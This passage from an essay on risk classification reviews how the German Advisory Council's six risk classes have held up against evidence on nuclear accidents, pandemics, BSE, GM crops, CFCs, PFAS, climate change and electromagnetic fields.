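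Researchers also disagree about whether reactors have become safer. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning from past accidents, depending on the database. An analysis in Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* found that accidents per reactor became much less frequent after Chernobyl, then levelled off. Raju's list fits the second finding better. It has five accidents in about 5,000 reactor-years up to 1989. At that rate, there would have been nine more in the next 9,500 reactor-years, but there was only Fukushima. However, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) found that accidents were becoming more severe as well as rarer. It estimated a 50 per cent chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, with 388 reactors in operation.

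New experience will settle these disputes slowly. Rose and Sweeting expected that more than one core melt could occur worldwide within a decade. Yet at the rate they estimated, 440 reactors would have about a 30 per cent chance of running for ten years without a core melt.

The dispute over liability gives another clue to how far the industry trusts its figures. Raju argues that the industry privately knows they are too unreliable for insurance. If an accident with a large release of radioactivity cost $100 billion, the expected loss at the frequency calculated for the EPR, about one in 13 million, would be less than $8,000 a year per reactor, so full insurance should be cheap. At the observed rate of about one in 5,000, the expected loss would be about $20 million. An operator who believed the calculated frequency would seem to have little reason to seek a limit on liability. This isn't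 proof, though, because an insurer must also be able to pay the $100 billion, however unlikely the claim.

So the Council was partly right about nuclear power. Analysts know the accident rate of the world's reactors to within a factor of a few, and could already have estimated it in 1998. For a particular new reactor, the calculated accident rate differs from the rate in the historical record by a factor of several hundred, and nobody can say with much confidence where the true rate lies. A government that relied on the calculated figure would be treating an uncertain probability as a known one. The first Damocles strategy is still sound, though, because making the possible disaster smaller helps whatever its probability.

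### Pandemics after COVID-19

The probability of infectious diseases, by contrast, is supposed to be unknown, but several researchers have estimated it. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*, a study from before COVID-19, assumed one influenza pandemic every 33 years, based on the three in the previous century.

*Pandemic risk* used an exceedance probability function, a method from the insurance industry that gives the probability that losses in a given period will exceed any chosen level, so small pandemics get a higher probability than large ones. The study found six influenza pandemics since the 1700s that each killed between 0.03 and 0.08 per cent of the world's population, equivalent to about 2 to 6 million people in 2017. It cited a modelling exercise for insurers that put the yearly probability of an influenza pandemic as bad as that of 1918 at 0.5 to 1 per cent.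 This is the kind of expert work the Council hoped insurers would do.

Other researchers have gone further back and included other diseases. *Pandemic Risk Management for Public Health Care Schemes* found between one and five pandemics per century, with an average of three, and about four per century over the past 300 years. *Post-COVID-19* (2024) counted only pandemics that killed at least a million people a year, and found that they came an average of 348 years apart before 1855 and 33 years apart since then.

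The last column of the table converts each estimate into the chance of at least one such pandemic in 25 years, assuming the yearly probability stays the same.

| Event and period | Yearly probability | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic, years 1 to 1855 (*Post-COVID-19*) | 0.3% | 7% |
| Influenza on the scale of 1918 (*Pandemic risk*) | 0.5–1% | 12–22% |
| Milder influenza pandemic, since the 1700s (*Pandemic risk*) | about 2% | 40% |
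| Influenza pandemic, 20th century (*Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*) | 3% | 54% |
| Any serious pandemic, past 300 years (*Pandemic Risk Management for Public Health Care Schemes*) | 4% | 64% |

The highest estimate is about 14 times the lowest, but much of the gap comes from counting different things. A catastrophe like 1918 is rarer than a milder pandemic. The choice of period also matters. The long interval before 1855 is a particularly doubtful guide to the present because old records are incomplete and, when far fewer people were alive, a disease had to kill a much larger share of them to reach a million deaths a year.

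COVID-19 did little to narrow the range. Adding it to the three influenza pandemics of the 20th century gives four in 120 years, or one every 30 years instead of one every 33. The historical record also provides little information about the deliberate release of a pathogen, which advances in biotechnology and AI might make easier.

Still, a factor of 14 is small compared with the gap between calculated and observed figures for reactors. The probability of a pandemic, a Cyclops risk, is arguably better known than the probability of a meltdown in a new reactor, a Damocles risk. The labels describe how confident experts were in 1998, and that confidence depended partly on how they had obtained their numbers. A probability calculated from an engineering model can look more certain than one based on a count of past events, even when it rests on more assumptions.

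Better estimates would also do less for pandemics than the order of the Cyclops strategies implies. If pandemics that kill 2 to 6 million people have a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year, they cause 40,000 to 120,000 deaths a year on average. If the probability were 1 per cent, this average would halve, and preparation would still be worth a great deal of money. Governments have mostly failed to prepare for reasons other than uncertainty about the probability. *Global health 2050* (Jamison, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle of panic and neglect among health aid donors. The share of this aid for global tasks, such as outbreak control and research, rose to 29 per cent in 2015 during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, then fell to 24 per cent by 2017. The report found that donors were losing interest again after COVID-19.

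COVID-19 also raises doubts about whether the possible damage from a Cyclops risk is known. Countries fared very differently, and Jamison and colleagues attribute much of the success of the best, such as Japan, to early action, isolation of the infected, quarantine, and support for people who had to stay at home. The damage depended heavily on emergency management, which comes last in the list of strategies for Cyclops risks. Experts can use the 1918 flu pandemic as a benchmark for the possible number of deaths, but it isn't an upper limit, and for an entirely new pathogen they may not know the extent of the damage any better than its probability.

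## Pythia and Pandora's Box: neither damage nor probability is known

The Council's Pythia and Pandora's Box classes cover risks where scientists can say that serious harm is possible but cannot reliably estimate its size or probability. In the Pandora's Box class, the harm would also be widespread and long-lasting. Klinke and Renn recommend precaution for both classes but order the measures differently for each.

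### The oracle and the box

Pythia was the priestess at Delphi, whom the Greeks consulted and whose answers were ambiguous. In the best-known story, she told King Croesus of Lydia that if he attacked Persia, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire. In the Pythia class, a great danger may similarly threaten, but nobody can say how probable it is, how large it would be or whom it would hit.

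Klinke and Renn call BSE the best example. They also list certain uses of genetic engineering and sudden changes in the climate, such as warming that reinforces itself or a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. (They put gradual climate change in the Cassandra class.)

Zeus created Pandora, the first woman, as a punishment after Prometheus stole fire for humanity. When she opened her box, every evil escaped and only hope stayed inside. The evils had done no damage while they were in the box, but nobody could put them back.

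The Pandora class covers human interventions in the environment that may cause widespread, persistent and irreversible damage. Scientists have only presumptions about the probability and extent of this damage. The examples are persistent organic pollutants, endocrine disruptors (chemicals that interfere with hormones) and lasting changes to ecosystems. The Bundesregierung summary stresses that such pollutants build up in living things. A small fish takes in a little of the poison and cannot break it down, a larger fish eats many small ones, and a bird that eats the larger fish may receive a harmful dose even though the water seemed almost clean.

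### The order of the strategies

| Priority | Pythia | Pandora's Box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Apply precaution strictly:** ALARA, best available control technology, technical standards, containment, relief funds, licensing, international conventions | **Develop substitutes:** research, incentives for less harmful substances, subsidies for other ways of producing the same goods |
| 2 | **Improve knowledge:** research on both probability and damage, an international early warning system | **Reduce and contain:** limits on where and when a substance may be released, environmental standards, tradable certificates, strict liability where useful |
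| 3 | **Manage emergencies:** containment, training, protective technology, international emergency groups | **Manage emergencies:** training, protective technology, relief funds |

ALARA stands for "as low as reasonably achievable" and comes from radiation protection. An operator must meet the legal limit and then keep reducing exposure as long as further reduction is worth the effort. Suppose a factory releases 100 kilograms a year of a suspect substance. One filter costs €1 million and cuts the release to 20 kilograms. A second costs another €1 million and cuts it to 10. A third would cost €20 million and remove one more kilogram. ALARA clearly requires the first filter, probably the second, and almost certainly not the third.

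To judge what is reasonable under ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), regulators normally compare the cost of a reduction with the harm it avoids. Radiation regulators can do this because they assume that harm rises in proportion to dose. For a Pythia risk, nobody knows whether a kilogram of the substance hurts no one or kills a hundred people. Regulators can still use ALARA to identify cheap reductions, but not to decide where to stop.

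Requiring the best available control technology avoids part of this problem. The term comes from American air pollution law, under which authorities decide for each new plant what the best obtainable equipment can achieve, taking cost into account. An official can check that a factory has the best filter without knowing how poisonous the smoke is. For the same reason, the rule treats harmless and deadly smoke much alike, and it does not help decide whether the factory should make the product.

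Containment limits where and when an activity takes place so that a mistake stays small. An authority might allow a new crop on three isolated fields for two years and review the results before deciding about the rest of the country. Klinke and Renn call such limits indispensable for Pythia risks. They work if the harm appears during the two years and stays within the fields. In 2003, companies grew a herbicide-resistant golf-course grass in a control area in Oregon, and researchers later found that its pollen had carried the gene to plants as far as 21 kilometres away.

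The Council also wanted funds to pay for damage, because insurers are unlikely to cover a loss of unknown size and probability. Its general recommendations include environmental liability funds. An industry can pay into a fund in advance, and victims can receive money even if nobody can prove which company harmed them. But whoever sets the contributions has to guess how much the fund will need.

The sources differ somewhat on what matters most for Pythia. Klinke and Renn put precaution first, as does the Council's decision diagram, while the federal government's summary gives most weight to basic research. Research may take decades, so a government needs some limits in the meantime, and it needs the research to learn whether it can lift them.

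For Pandora risks, waiting for research is much more expensive. Suppose factories release 1,000 tonnes of a substance every year while scientists spend ten years investigating it. The amount in the environment at the end is:

yearly release × lifetime × (1 − e^(−10/lifetime))

Here the lifetime is the average time before a molecule breaks down. If it is one month, about 83 tonnes are present after ten years, and nearly all of that disappears within six months of a ban. If it is 100 years, about 9,500 tonnes are present, and 5,800 of them remain half a century after the ban. Ending the need for such a substance is the most useful step a government can take, so substitutes are the first priority.

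But a substitute can turn out to be just as bad, so the Council also recommended using a greater variety of substances and processes. Suppose every new chemical has a 5 per cent chance of proving seriously harmful. If one chemical serves the whole market, there is a 5 per cent chance of a very large problem. If ten share the market, there is a 40 per cent chance of at least one problem, but it will probably be about a tenth of the size. The expected damage is the same. Variety is still attractive when the largest disasters are those nobody could repair, although regulators then have to test ten chemicals instead of one.

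### Two ways to draw the line

In 1999, Klinke and Renn separated the two classes mainly by ubiquity, persistency and irreversibility. Their examples do not quite follow this rule. They put the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet in the Pythia class, although it would raise the sea by several metres on every coast for thousands of years.

A table in the same paper also distinguishes the two classes by listing Pythia under "uncertainty" and Pandora under "ignorance", where probability and damage are "highly unknown to science". Their 2002 paper developed this distinction further. For a Pythia risk, scientists have shown that the cause can produce the harm, but not how often or how severely. For a Pandora risk, the causal link is only a credible assumption.

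Two yes-or-no questions produce four combinations, and the Council had classes for two of them.

| | Damage would be widespread and lasting | Damage would be limited or temporary |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal link shown** | no class | Pythia |
| **Causal link only a credible assumption** | Pandora's Box | no class |

CFCs belong in the top left cell. The 2002 paper uses them as an example of Pandora, but by then scientists had known for more than a decade that CFCs destroy ozone. The ice sheet belongs there too, because nobody doubts that enough warming melts ice. Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold (2004) partly fill this gap in *The precautionary principle*. They reserve precaution for uncertain threats and call for prevention where a threat is both serious and certain. They count ubiquity and persistency as signs of seriousness, so a regulator would presume that such a substance should be banned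 or restricted unless its defenders showed an overriding need for it.

The bottom right cell might contain a food colouring that leaves the body within a day and that a few doctors suspect of causing migraines. Genetically modified crops are harder to place. The Council put certain releases in the Pythia class, although nobody had shown that the crops caused ecological harm. The crops belong with the food colouring if an escaped gene would die out, but in Pandora's Box if it would spread and never disappear.

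Klinke and Renn also describe an imaginary substance that moves from Pandora to Pythia because people manage to limit its spread. The move makes sense under the 1999 definition but not under the 2002 one, because containing a substance does not show how it affects those exposed to it.

It would be simpler to separate the classes by persistence and spread alone, and to assess proof of harm separately. The two lists of strategies differ because persistence determines how much a government loses by waiting. Proof affects how strong the case for a ban is, but a persistent chemical needs a substitute whether its harm is proven or only likely.

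### BSE and the deaths that did not come

British vets identified BSE in 1986, and the epidemic in cattle peaked in 1992, with more than 36,000 confirmed cases that year. In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, and that BSE was the most likely explanation. Laboratory work soon strengthened the case for a link. But epidemiologists did not know how long the human disease took to develop or how much infected beef a person had to eat to catch it, so their projections of human cases in Britain varied enormously.

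| Estimate | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Projection of 1997 | 75 to 80,000 |
| Upper limit in a projection of 2000 | 136,000 |
| Future deaths from infected beef, projection of 2002 | 50 to 50,000 |
| Recorded deaths | 178 |

Yearly deaths peaked at 28 in 2000, and there have been hardly any since 2011. About 50 more people have died in other countries. The highest projection was more than 700 times the recorded number, but the epidemiologists had acknowledged how little they knew, and their ranges included the true figure.

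The measures of 1996 only partly explain the low number of deaths. People had eaten most of the infected meat before then, so the main reason is that the disease passes from cattle to people far less easily than many had feared. Some uncertainty remains because tests on stored appendixes suggested that about one Briton in 2,000 carries the abnormal protein linked to the disease. Nearly all patients so far have shared a genetic type found in about 40 per cent of the population, so carriers with other genetic types may become ill much later, or never.

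The authorities had to decide how strict to be long before they knew any of this. According to CORDIS's *Advisory group praises UK culling programme but rejects German alternative*, Germany asked for permission, in certain cases, to cull only the animals born around the same time as an infected cow. The European Union's scientific committee preferred to keep the rule requiring the full cohort to be killed, because this gave consumers additional safety. It judged that people could safely eat cheek meat, but wanted brains and eyes kept out of food. ALARA is so difficult to apply to Pythia risks because, although the committee could tell which choice was safer, nobody knew how many lives it would save.

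The German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt) counts BSE, benzene and radioactivity among the cases where governments acted too late. It argues that the damage from such delays far exceeds the profits that manufacturers made before the ban. In all these cases the suspicion proved correct. To find out how often precaution is worthwhile, one would also have to count the suspicions that proved wrong and the cost of acting on them. BSE supports early precaution better than late precaution, because farmers could have stopped feeding cattle remains to cattle at little cost, whereas Britain later had to slaughter millions of animals.

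### Genetically modified crops after three decades

In the late 1990s, farmers in the United States, Canada and Argentina planted more and more genetically modified maize, soya, cotton and oilseed rape, with very little public debate. In 1999, European environment ministers effectively halted new approvals. Five years later, the German government's expert council on the environment (SRU), a different body from the WBGU, still considered both the probability and the extent of ecological damage uncertain. This is essentially the definition of Pythia, and SRU (2004) cited the WBGU's work to support its judgement.

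Farmers now grow such crops on about 200 million hectares. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from the crops then on sale were less safe than other foods. It had compared long-term health data from North America, where people had eaten them since the 1990s, with data from western Europe, where caution about the crops meant that people mostly had not. This was not a planned experiment, and a comparison of whole populations could reveal a large effect on a disease but would easily miss a small one.

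The committee also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, but it called the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. Farmers had sprayed the same herbicide on resistant crops year after year, and the weeds that survived it multiplied. This harm is expensive, but it is a familiar consequence of relying on one herbicide, unlike the unknown effects on soil bacteria that had worried some scientists in the 1990s.

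So the best-studied crops have moved well out of the Pythia class. The evidence mostly concerns a few species with added resistance to herbicides or insects. It has little bearing on gene drives, for example, which scientists design to spread a gene through a whole wild population. A working gene drive would be intentionally widespread and possibly irreversible, so it would resemble Pandora's Box much more closely than a field of modified maize does.

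### CFCs and persistent pollutants

Industry introduced CFCs around 1930 as safe coolants because they were neither flammable nor toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the gases would rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. At that point CFCs fitted the Pandora class because they were everywhere, they lasted for decades, and the harm was still only a credible assumption. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while research aircraft over Antarctica were measuring high levels of reactive chlorine where ozone was disappearing.

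Governments therefore committed to cuts shortly before the strongest evidence arrived, partly because chemical companies could develop substitutes. This is the best support so far for the order of the Pandora strategies. Even so, scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 state only around 2066, almost eighty years after the treaty.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the main substitutes for CFCs, contain no chlorine and barely affect the ozone layer, but many of them are powerful greenhouse gases. Replacing CFCs with HFCs was still a great improvement. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 covered HFCs, but governments did not agree to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol until 2016, nearly three decades after adopting that treaty.

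Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants in 2001. It first covered twelve substances or groups of substances, including DDT, dioxins and the PCBs used in electrical equipment, and now covers more than thirty. Most are listed for elimination, but a few remain legal for certain purposes, such as DDT for malaria control. Clean-up can be slow even with a treaty. Most industrial countries stopped making PCBs by the 1980s, but old transformers still contain large amounts, and many countries were far behind on the convention's target of taking such equipment out of use by 2025.

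A committee of experts examines each proposed addition to the convention. The substance must persist, for instance with a half-life of more than two months in water or six months in soil. It must also accumulate in living things and travel long distances. A listing also requires evidence of harm to people or the environment.

### Duration and spread as stand-ins for severity

Klinke and Renn go further than the convention in their 2002 paper. They recommend judging a risk by its ubiquity, irreversibility and duration when nobody knows how severe the harm would be. Renn and colleagues also consider such criteria an excellent guide for an early warning system when the effects are still unknown. Chemists can measure how long a substance lasts in water before anyone knows what it does. Irreversibility is harder to assess, because nobody can tell whether an unknown harm could be repaired. In practice,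 the question becomes whether anyone could recover the substance after its release.

The advice would have worked very well for CFCs. Toxicologists in the 1930s had no reason to suspect them, but a rule based on lifetime and spread would have flagged them forty years before Molina and Rowland did. CFCs were used because they were stable, and that stability let them reach the stratosphere intact.

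Renn and colleagues tested the idea with a series of filters for organic chemicals. After calibration, the filters completely separated the dangerous chemicals named in the Montreal, Kyoto and Stockholm agreements from economically important chemicals produced in large volumes. The result is less impressive because the calibration used data on historical chemicals. A harder test would calibrate the filters on one group of chemicals and apply them to another. A large production volume also does not prove that a chemical is safe. Benzene, for instance, is one of the world's most widely produced chemicals and causes leukaemia.

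The stand-ins miss substances that do great harm and then disappear. The sleeping pill thalidomide leaves the body within about two days, but around 1960 it caused severe malformations in some 10,000 children whose mothers had taken it. In South Asia, vets gave cattle the painkiller diclofenac, which breaks down fairly quickly. Vultures that ate the carcasses of recently treated cattle died of kidney failure, and within about fifteen years some species had declined by more than 95 per cent. The loss has lasted far longer than the drug, so a substance's lifetime can be a completely wrong guide to how long its damage will last.

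The criteria of persistence and ubiquity also cover some harmless substances. Glass lasts for thousands of years, and argon, an inert gas, makes up almost one per cent of the air everywhere on Earth. The Council's requirement of a well-founded suspicion excludes such obvious cases, but not the many new materials that nobody has yet had time to suspect.

Suppose, for example, that 20 out of 1,000 new chemicals are seriously harmful, and that 15 of those 20 are persistent, as are 100 of the 980 harmless ones. A rule based on persistence would select 115 chemicals, only 13 per cent of them harmful, and would miss five harmful ones. If the selected chemicals were then examined more closely, this would be an excellent result, because officials would find three quarters of the harmful chemicals by testing about a ninth of the total. If the selected chemicals were banned, society would lose 100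 harmless chemicals to stop 15 harmful ones. A ban could still be worthwhile if the harm from the 15 would last for centuries, but only if the harmless chemicals were easy to replace.

### PFAS

PFAS are thousands of synthetic chemicals whose very strong carbon-fluorine bonds make them resistant to water, grease and heat. Manufacturers have used them since the mid-twentieth century in non-stick pans, rainproof clothing, firefighting foam and many industrial processes. Some break down into other PFAS, but hardly any break down completely in nature.

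Two of the oldest, PFOS and PFOA, no longer fit the Pandora class as the 2002 paper defines it, because the evidence of harm is now strong. A panel of scientists studied about 69,000 people who had drunk water polluted with PFOA near a chemical plant in West Virginia. By 2012 it had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. The parties to the Stockholm Convention listed PFOS in 2009 and PFOA in 2019, more than half a century after production began. In 2024 the United States set a drinking water limit of four parts per trillion for each.

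Industry found substitutes, but many of these were other PFAS. One of the best known is GenX, which DuPont developed to replace PFOA. It leaves the body faster, but it also persists in the environment, and researchers soon found it in a river that supplies drinking water in North Carolina. GenX damaged the liver in animal tests. When regulators examine such chemicals one at a time, a company can replace each restricted substance with a close relative that is much less well understood.

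In 2023, Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed that the European Union restrict around 10,000 PFAS together. They argued mainly that because these chemicals or their breakdown products hardly disappear, concentrations will keep rising as long as anyone releases them, and any harm scientists discover later will be almost impossible to reverse. The proposal applies the advice of the 2002 paper to a whole family of chemicals.

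Manufacturers object that the family is too varied for a single rule. They point to fluoropolymers such as the coating of non-stick pans, whose molecules are too large to enter cells and which surgeons have implanted in patients for decades. They may well be right about the finished material, but factories have used PFOA and similar substances to make it and released them into rivers and air. The five countries proposed delaying the restriction by an extra five or twelve years for some uses that had no good substitute.

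## Cassandra and Medusa: the facts are known and the reaction does not fit them

For Cassandra and Medusa risks, experts believe they know roughly how likely the damage is and how large it would be. Cassandra risks have a high probability of causing great damage, but so far in the future that people do too little about them. Many people fear Medusa risks and protest against them, although the probability and the damage are both low. Klinke and Renn recommend mainly discourse-based management for the two classes, since better calculations alone would not change how people react.

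### Definitions and strategies

The god Apollo gave the Trojan princess Cassandra the gift of prophecy. When she rejected him, he cursed her so that nobody would believe her. She correctly foretold that the Greeks would defeat Troy, but the Trojans ignored her. The Cassandra class contains risks with high probability, high damage and a long delay between cause and damage. The main examples are gradual human-caused climate change and the loss of biological diversity.

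Medusa was one of three Gorgons, sisters with snakes for hair, and anyone who looked at her turned to stone. The Council chose her because the Gorgons terrified people although they did not exist. The image is slightly awkward because Medusa was deadly in the story. In the Medusa class, probability and damage are low but mobilization potential is high. Klinke and Renn's example is electromagnetic fields, such as those around power lines and mobile phones, which people cannot normally see or feel. They consider the class relevant only where lay people and experts judge a risk very differently. Medusa was also the only mortal Gorgon, which Klinke and Renn take to mean that argument, research and communication can overcome such a risk.

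| Priority | Cassandra | Medusa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Strengthen long-term responsibility:** voluntary commitments by states and companies, codes of conduct, funds, participation, international coordination | **Build confidence:** independent institutions that inform the public, participation in licensing, social research on the causes of protest, international control |
| 2 | **Reduce the risk steadily:** substitutes, limits on quantities, tradable certificates, fees, strict liability where useful | **Improve knowledge:** research to make the assessment more certain, government support for basic research |
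| 3 | **Plan for contingencies:** restoring damaged land, emergency protection, containment, training | **Communicate about the risk:** two-way communication, involvement of citizens, informed consent |

Medusa is the only class without emergency plans, because nobody expects an emergency.

Klinke and Renn write that neither class involves scientific uncertainty. The Council is more cautious in its table in the Bundesregierung text, where it rates the certainty of the damage estimate "rather high" for both classes but the certainty of the probability estimate "rather low". For climate change, this was a fair judgement in 1998. For electromagnetic fields, it means the Council was not very sure that the probability of harm was low, so a worried citizen had a better case than the description of the class suggests.

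### Why Cassandra needs a delay

The Council created the Cassandra class for risks that are very likely to cause great damage, but only after a long delay. None of the six classes covers a probable catastrophe that is about to happen, because a high probability of great damage puts a risk in the prohibited area. An authority would not need a risk class to decide to close a factory that was very likely to poison a whole town next month. If the same poison took forty years to make people ill, the factory might well stay open.

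The Council places Cassandra risks in the prohibited area too, despite the delay, and explains that politicians and the public often fail to see them as unacceptable. According to Klinke and Renn, the long wait creates a false impression of safety, and people can excuse inaction by hoping that someone will find a remedy in time. They add that governments face elections every few years, so they have little reason to spend money on a danger decades away.

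Economic calculation can make the problem worse. Economists usually discount future costs, which means that they count them for less the later they occur. Suppose an activity will certainly cause €1 billion of damage in 100 years. With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, its present value is:

€1 billion / 1.05^100 ≈ €7.6 million

At 1 per cent, the present value would be about €370 million. Two officials who agree about the damage can therefore differ by a factor of almost 50 over how much to spend on preventing it. Some discounting is reasonable, because money invested today can grow and later generations may be richer. But more research on the damage would not settle which rate to use, and this supports the view that Cassandra risks need public deliberation.

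A long delay between exposure and illness also hides the evidence of harm. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain's asbestos imports did not peak until the early 1970s, and the country did not ban the last common form until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, develops so long after exposure that it was still killing more than 2,000 people a year in Britain two decades after the ban. By the time enough people had died to alarm everyone, it was too late to prevent most of the deaths.

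Yet the Council asks only for a steady reduction of Cassandra risks, not the bans it considers elsewhere in the prohibited area. This makes sense for climate change, because a government that banned all fossil fuels tomorrow would cut off heating and food deliveries. However, steady reduction also lets each government leave the largest cuts to the next one.

### Why climate change is in two classes

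Klinke and Renn's summary table lists "anthropogenic climate change" under Cassandra and "greenhouse effect" under Pythia. The Pythia entry covers only sudden, non-linear changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The same emissions contribute to both risks, but scientists know much more about gradual warming than about these sudden changes.

Early warnings about climate change, a Cassandra risk, were mostly accurate. In 1979 a group of American scientists under Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues later checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, and 14 were consistent after the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate.

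The relation between emissions and gradual warming is also fairly simple. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the Earth by about 0.45°C. At 40 billion tonnes a year, the warming is about:

40 / 1,000 × 0.45°C = 0.018°C a year

This amounts to almost 0.2°C per decade. No comparable formula exists for the year in which an ice sheet begins an unstoppable retreat.

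The delay between emissions and harm varies more than the definition of Cassandra implies. A tonne of carbon dioxide has most of its effect on temperature within about a decade. Warming seems slow mainly because it depends on total emissions since the industrial revolution, and each year adds little to that total. Sea level responds much more slowly and will keep rising for centuries after temperatures stop rising. Rising seas therefore fit the definition better than heatwaves, which are already killing people.

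Separating the risk of gradual warming from the risk of sudden climate changes can help a government choose its arguments and measures. Cutting emissions reduces both risks. But a government can plan fairly precisely for gradual warming, for example by planting trees that will tolerate the summers of 2060, whereas it has to prepare for sudden changes without knowing when or whether they will come.

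### Testing the Cassandra strategies

Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose from about 24 billion tonnes in 1998 to more than 37 billion in 2024. The Council predicted that warnings would lead to too little action, and so far it has been right.

Many people may fail to act because they doubt that others will join them, not because they disbelieve the warnings. In a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, published in 2024 by Peter Andre and colleagues, 89 per cent wanted their government to do more to fight global warming, and 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income each month to the cause. Respondents guessed that only 43 per cent of their fellow citizens would do the same. The true willingness to give is probably lower than 69 per cent,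 because it is easy to promise money in a survey. Still, the result suggests that the Trojan story, in which nobody believes Cassandra, fits only partly. A campaign to raise awareness of the danger would do little to change people's doubts about whether others will act.

Klinke and Renn put voluntary commitments first and legal limits second. European car makers provided a good test of this order. In 1998 they promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, but the average that year was about 154 grams. The European Union then set a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015, with fines, and the industry met it two years early. Some of this reduction appeared only in official tests, because the gap between test results and real driving widened, but the binding limit still clearly worked better than the promise. The EU's tradable emission certificates,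 an instrument from the second strategy, have also worked well. Emissions from the power stations and factories they cover have roughly halved since 2005, although subsidies for renewable energy contributed to the fall.

Long-term responsibility can work if it binds later governments. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that its climate law violated young people's rights by leaving too much of the necessary emissions cuts until after 2030. Parliament then raised the 2030 target from a 55 to a 65 per cent cut from 1990 levels and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. In 2024, however, it weakened the yearly targets for individual sectors such as transport. The ruling gave future generations some protection from short election periods, but it could not remove the pressure those periods put on politicians.

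Biological diversity shows how the delay can also be useful. Ecologists often estimate the number of species in a habitat with this formula:

S = c × A^z

Ecologists estimate the number of species S in an area A with the equation S = cA^z, where c and z are constants fitted to data. With a typical z of 0.25, a forest that loses 90 per cent of its area will eventually lose 44 per cent of its species, because 0.1^0.25 is about 0.56. Bird counts in Kenyan rainforest suggest that a 1,000-hectare fragment takes about 50 years to lose half the species it will eventually lose. At that rate, this forest would lose about 11 per cent of its species in the first 20 years. Another 33 per cent would still be alive but heading for extinction, and people could save many of them by letting the forest grow back.

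Some ecologists argue that the formula exaggerates extinctions, so the size of the loss is less certain than the loss itself. This uncertainty fits the Council's cautious rating of probability. Governments have responded even more weakly to biodiversity loss than to climate change. In 2010 they adopted twenty global biodiversity targets, and by 2020 they had fully met none.

### Electromagnetic fields since 1998

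Medusa's standard example, electromagnetic fields, covers two kinds of field. Power lines and household appliances produce fields of very low frequency. Mobile phones, masts and wireless networks use radio waves, which have much higher frequencies. Neither kind carries enough energy to break chemical bonds, as X-rays can. Strong radio waves heat tissue, and governments set exposure limits to prevent this, so most of the dispute is about possible effects below those limits.

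In 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which belongs to the World Health Organization (WHO), classified very low-frequency magnetic fields as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". An analysis of several studies had found that leukaemia was about twice as common among children whose homes had an average field of at least 0.4 microtesla. Only 0.8 per cent of the children had such high exposure. If the fields really doubled the risk for this group, they would cause this share of all cases:

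0.008 × (2 − 1) / (1 + 0.008 × (2 − 1)) ≈ 0.8%

In a country with 600 cases of childhood leukaemia a year, that would be about five of them. A pooled analysis in 2022 found no increase in more recent studies, and nobody knows exactly why the link faded.

IARC put radio waves in the same category in 2011. The most important evidence came from Interphone, a study in 13 countries that compared people who had brain tumours with people who did not. The tenth of users who reported the most hours on the phone had a 40 per cent higher risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour. But regular users as a whole had a 19 per cent lower risk than other people. Phones almost certainly do not protect against brain tumours, so the lower risk probably came from errors in how participants were selected or in what they remembered. The same errors could have produced the higher risk among heavy users.

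Newspapers often misunderstood both classifications. IARC rates how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer under some conditions. It does not estimate how many people will get cancer from ordinary use. "Possibly carcinogenic" means that the evidence is limited and chance or bias could explain it.

The WHO then commissioned a series of reviews on radio waves, most of which were published in 2024 and 2025. One team, led by Ken Karipidis of the Australian radiation protection agency, analysed 63 articles on cancer in people. It put the risk of glioma among phone users at 1.01 times the risk among non-users, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.13. The risk did not rise with years of use or hours of calls. The team was moderately certain that mobile phones do not increase the risk of brain tumours. Cancer registries support this conclusion, since the rate of brain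 tumours stayed fairly steady in many countries while phones became almost universal.

Another team, led by Meike Mevissen of the University of Bern, reviewed animal experiments and concluded with high certainty that radio waves increased gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. Much of the evidence came from an American government experiment that exposed rats to radio waves for nine hours a day over two years. In each of the groups with the highest exposure, five or six of the 90 males developed the heart tumour, compared with none of the 90 controls. However, the highest dose was 75 times the international limit for the public's whole-body exposure, and the exposed males lived longer than the controls.

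In 2025, a group of critics, including Ronald Melnick, who had helped to design the American experiment, argued that the WHO reviews gave no assurance of safety. They objected that studies of people often counted anyone who made one call a week as a regular user, which could hide a risk to heavy users. Karipidis's team also looked at total hours of calls, which weakens this objection somewhat. The critics also complained that several reviewers had served on the commission that writes the exposure limits. This does not show that any result is wrong, but it matters for Medusa's first strategy, which depends on institutions that the public regards as independent.

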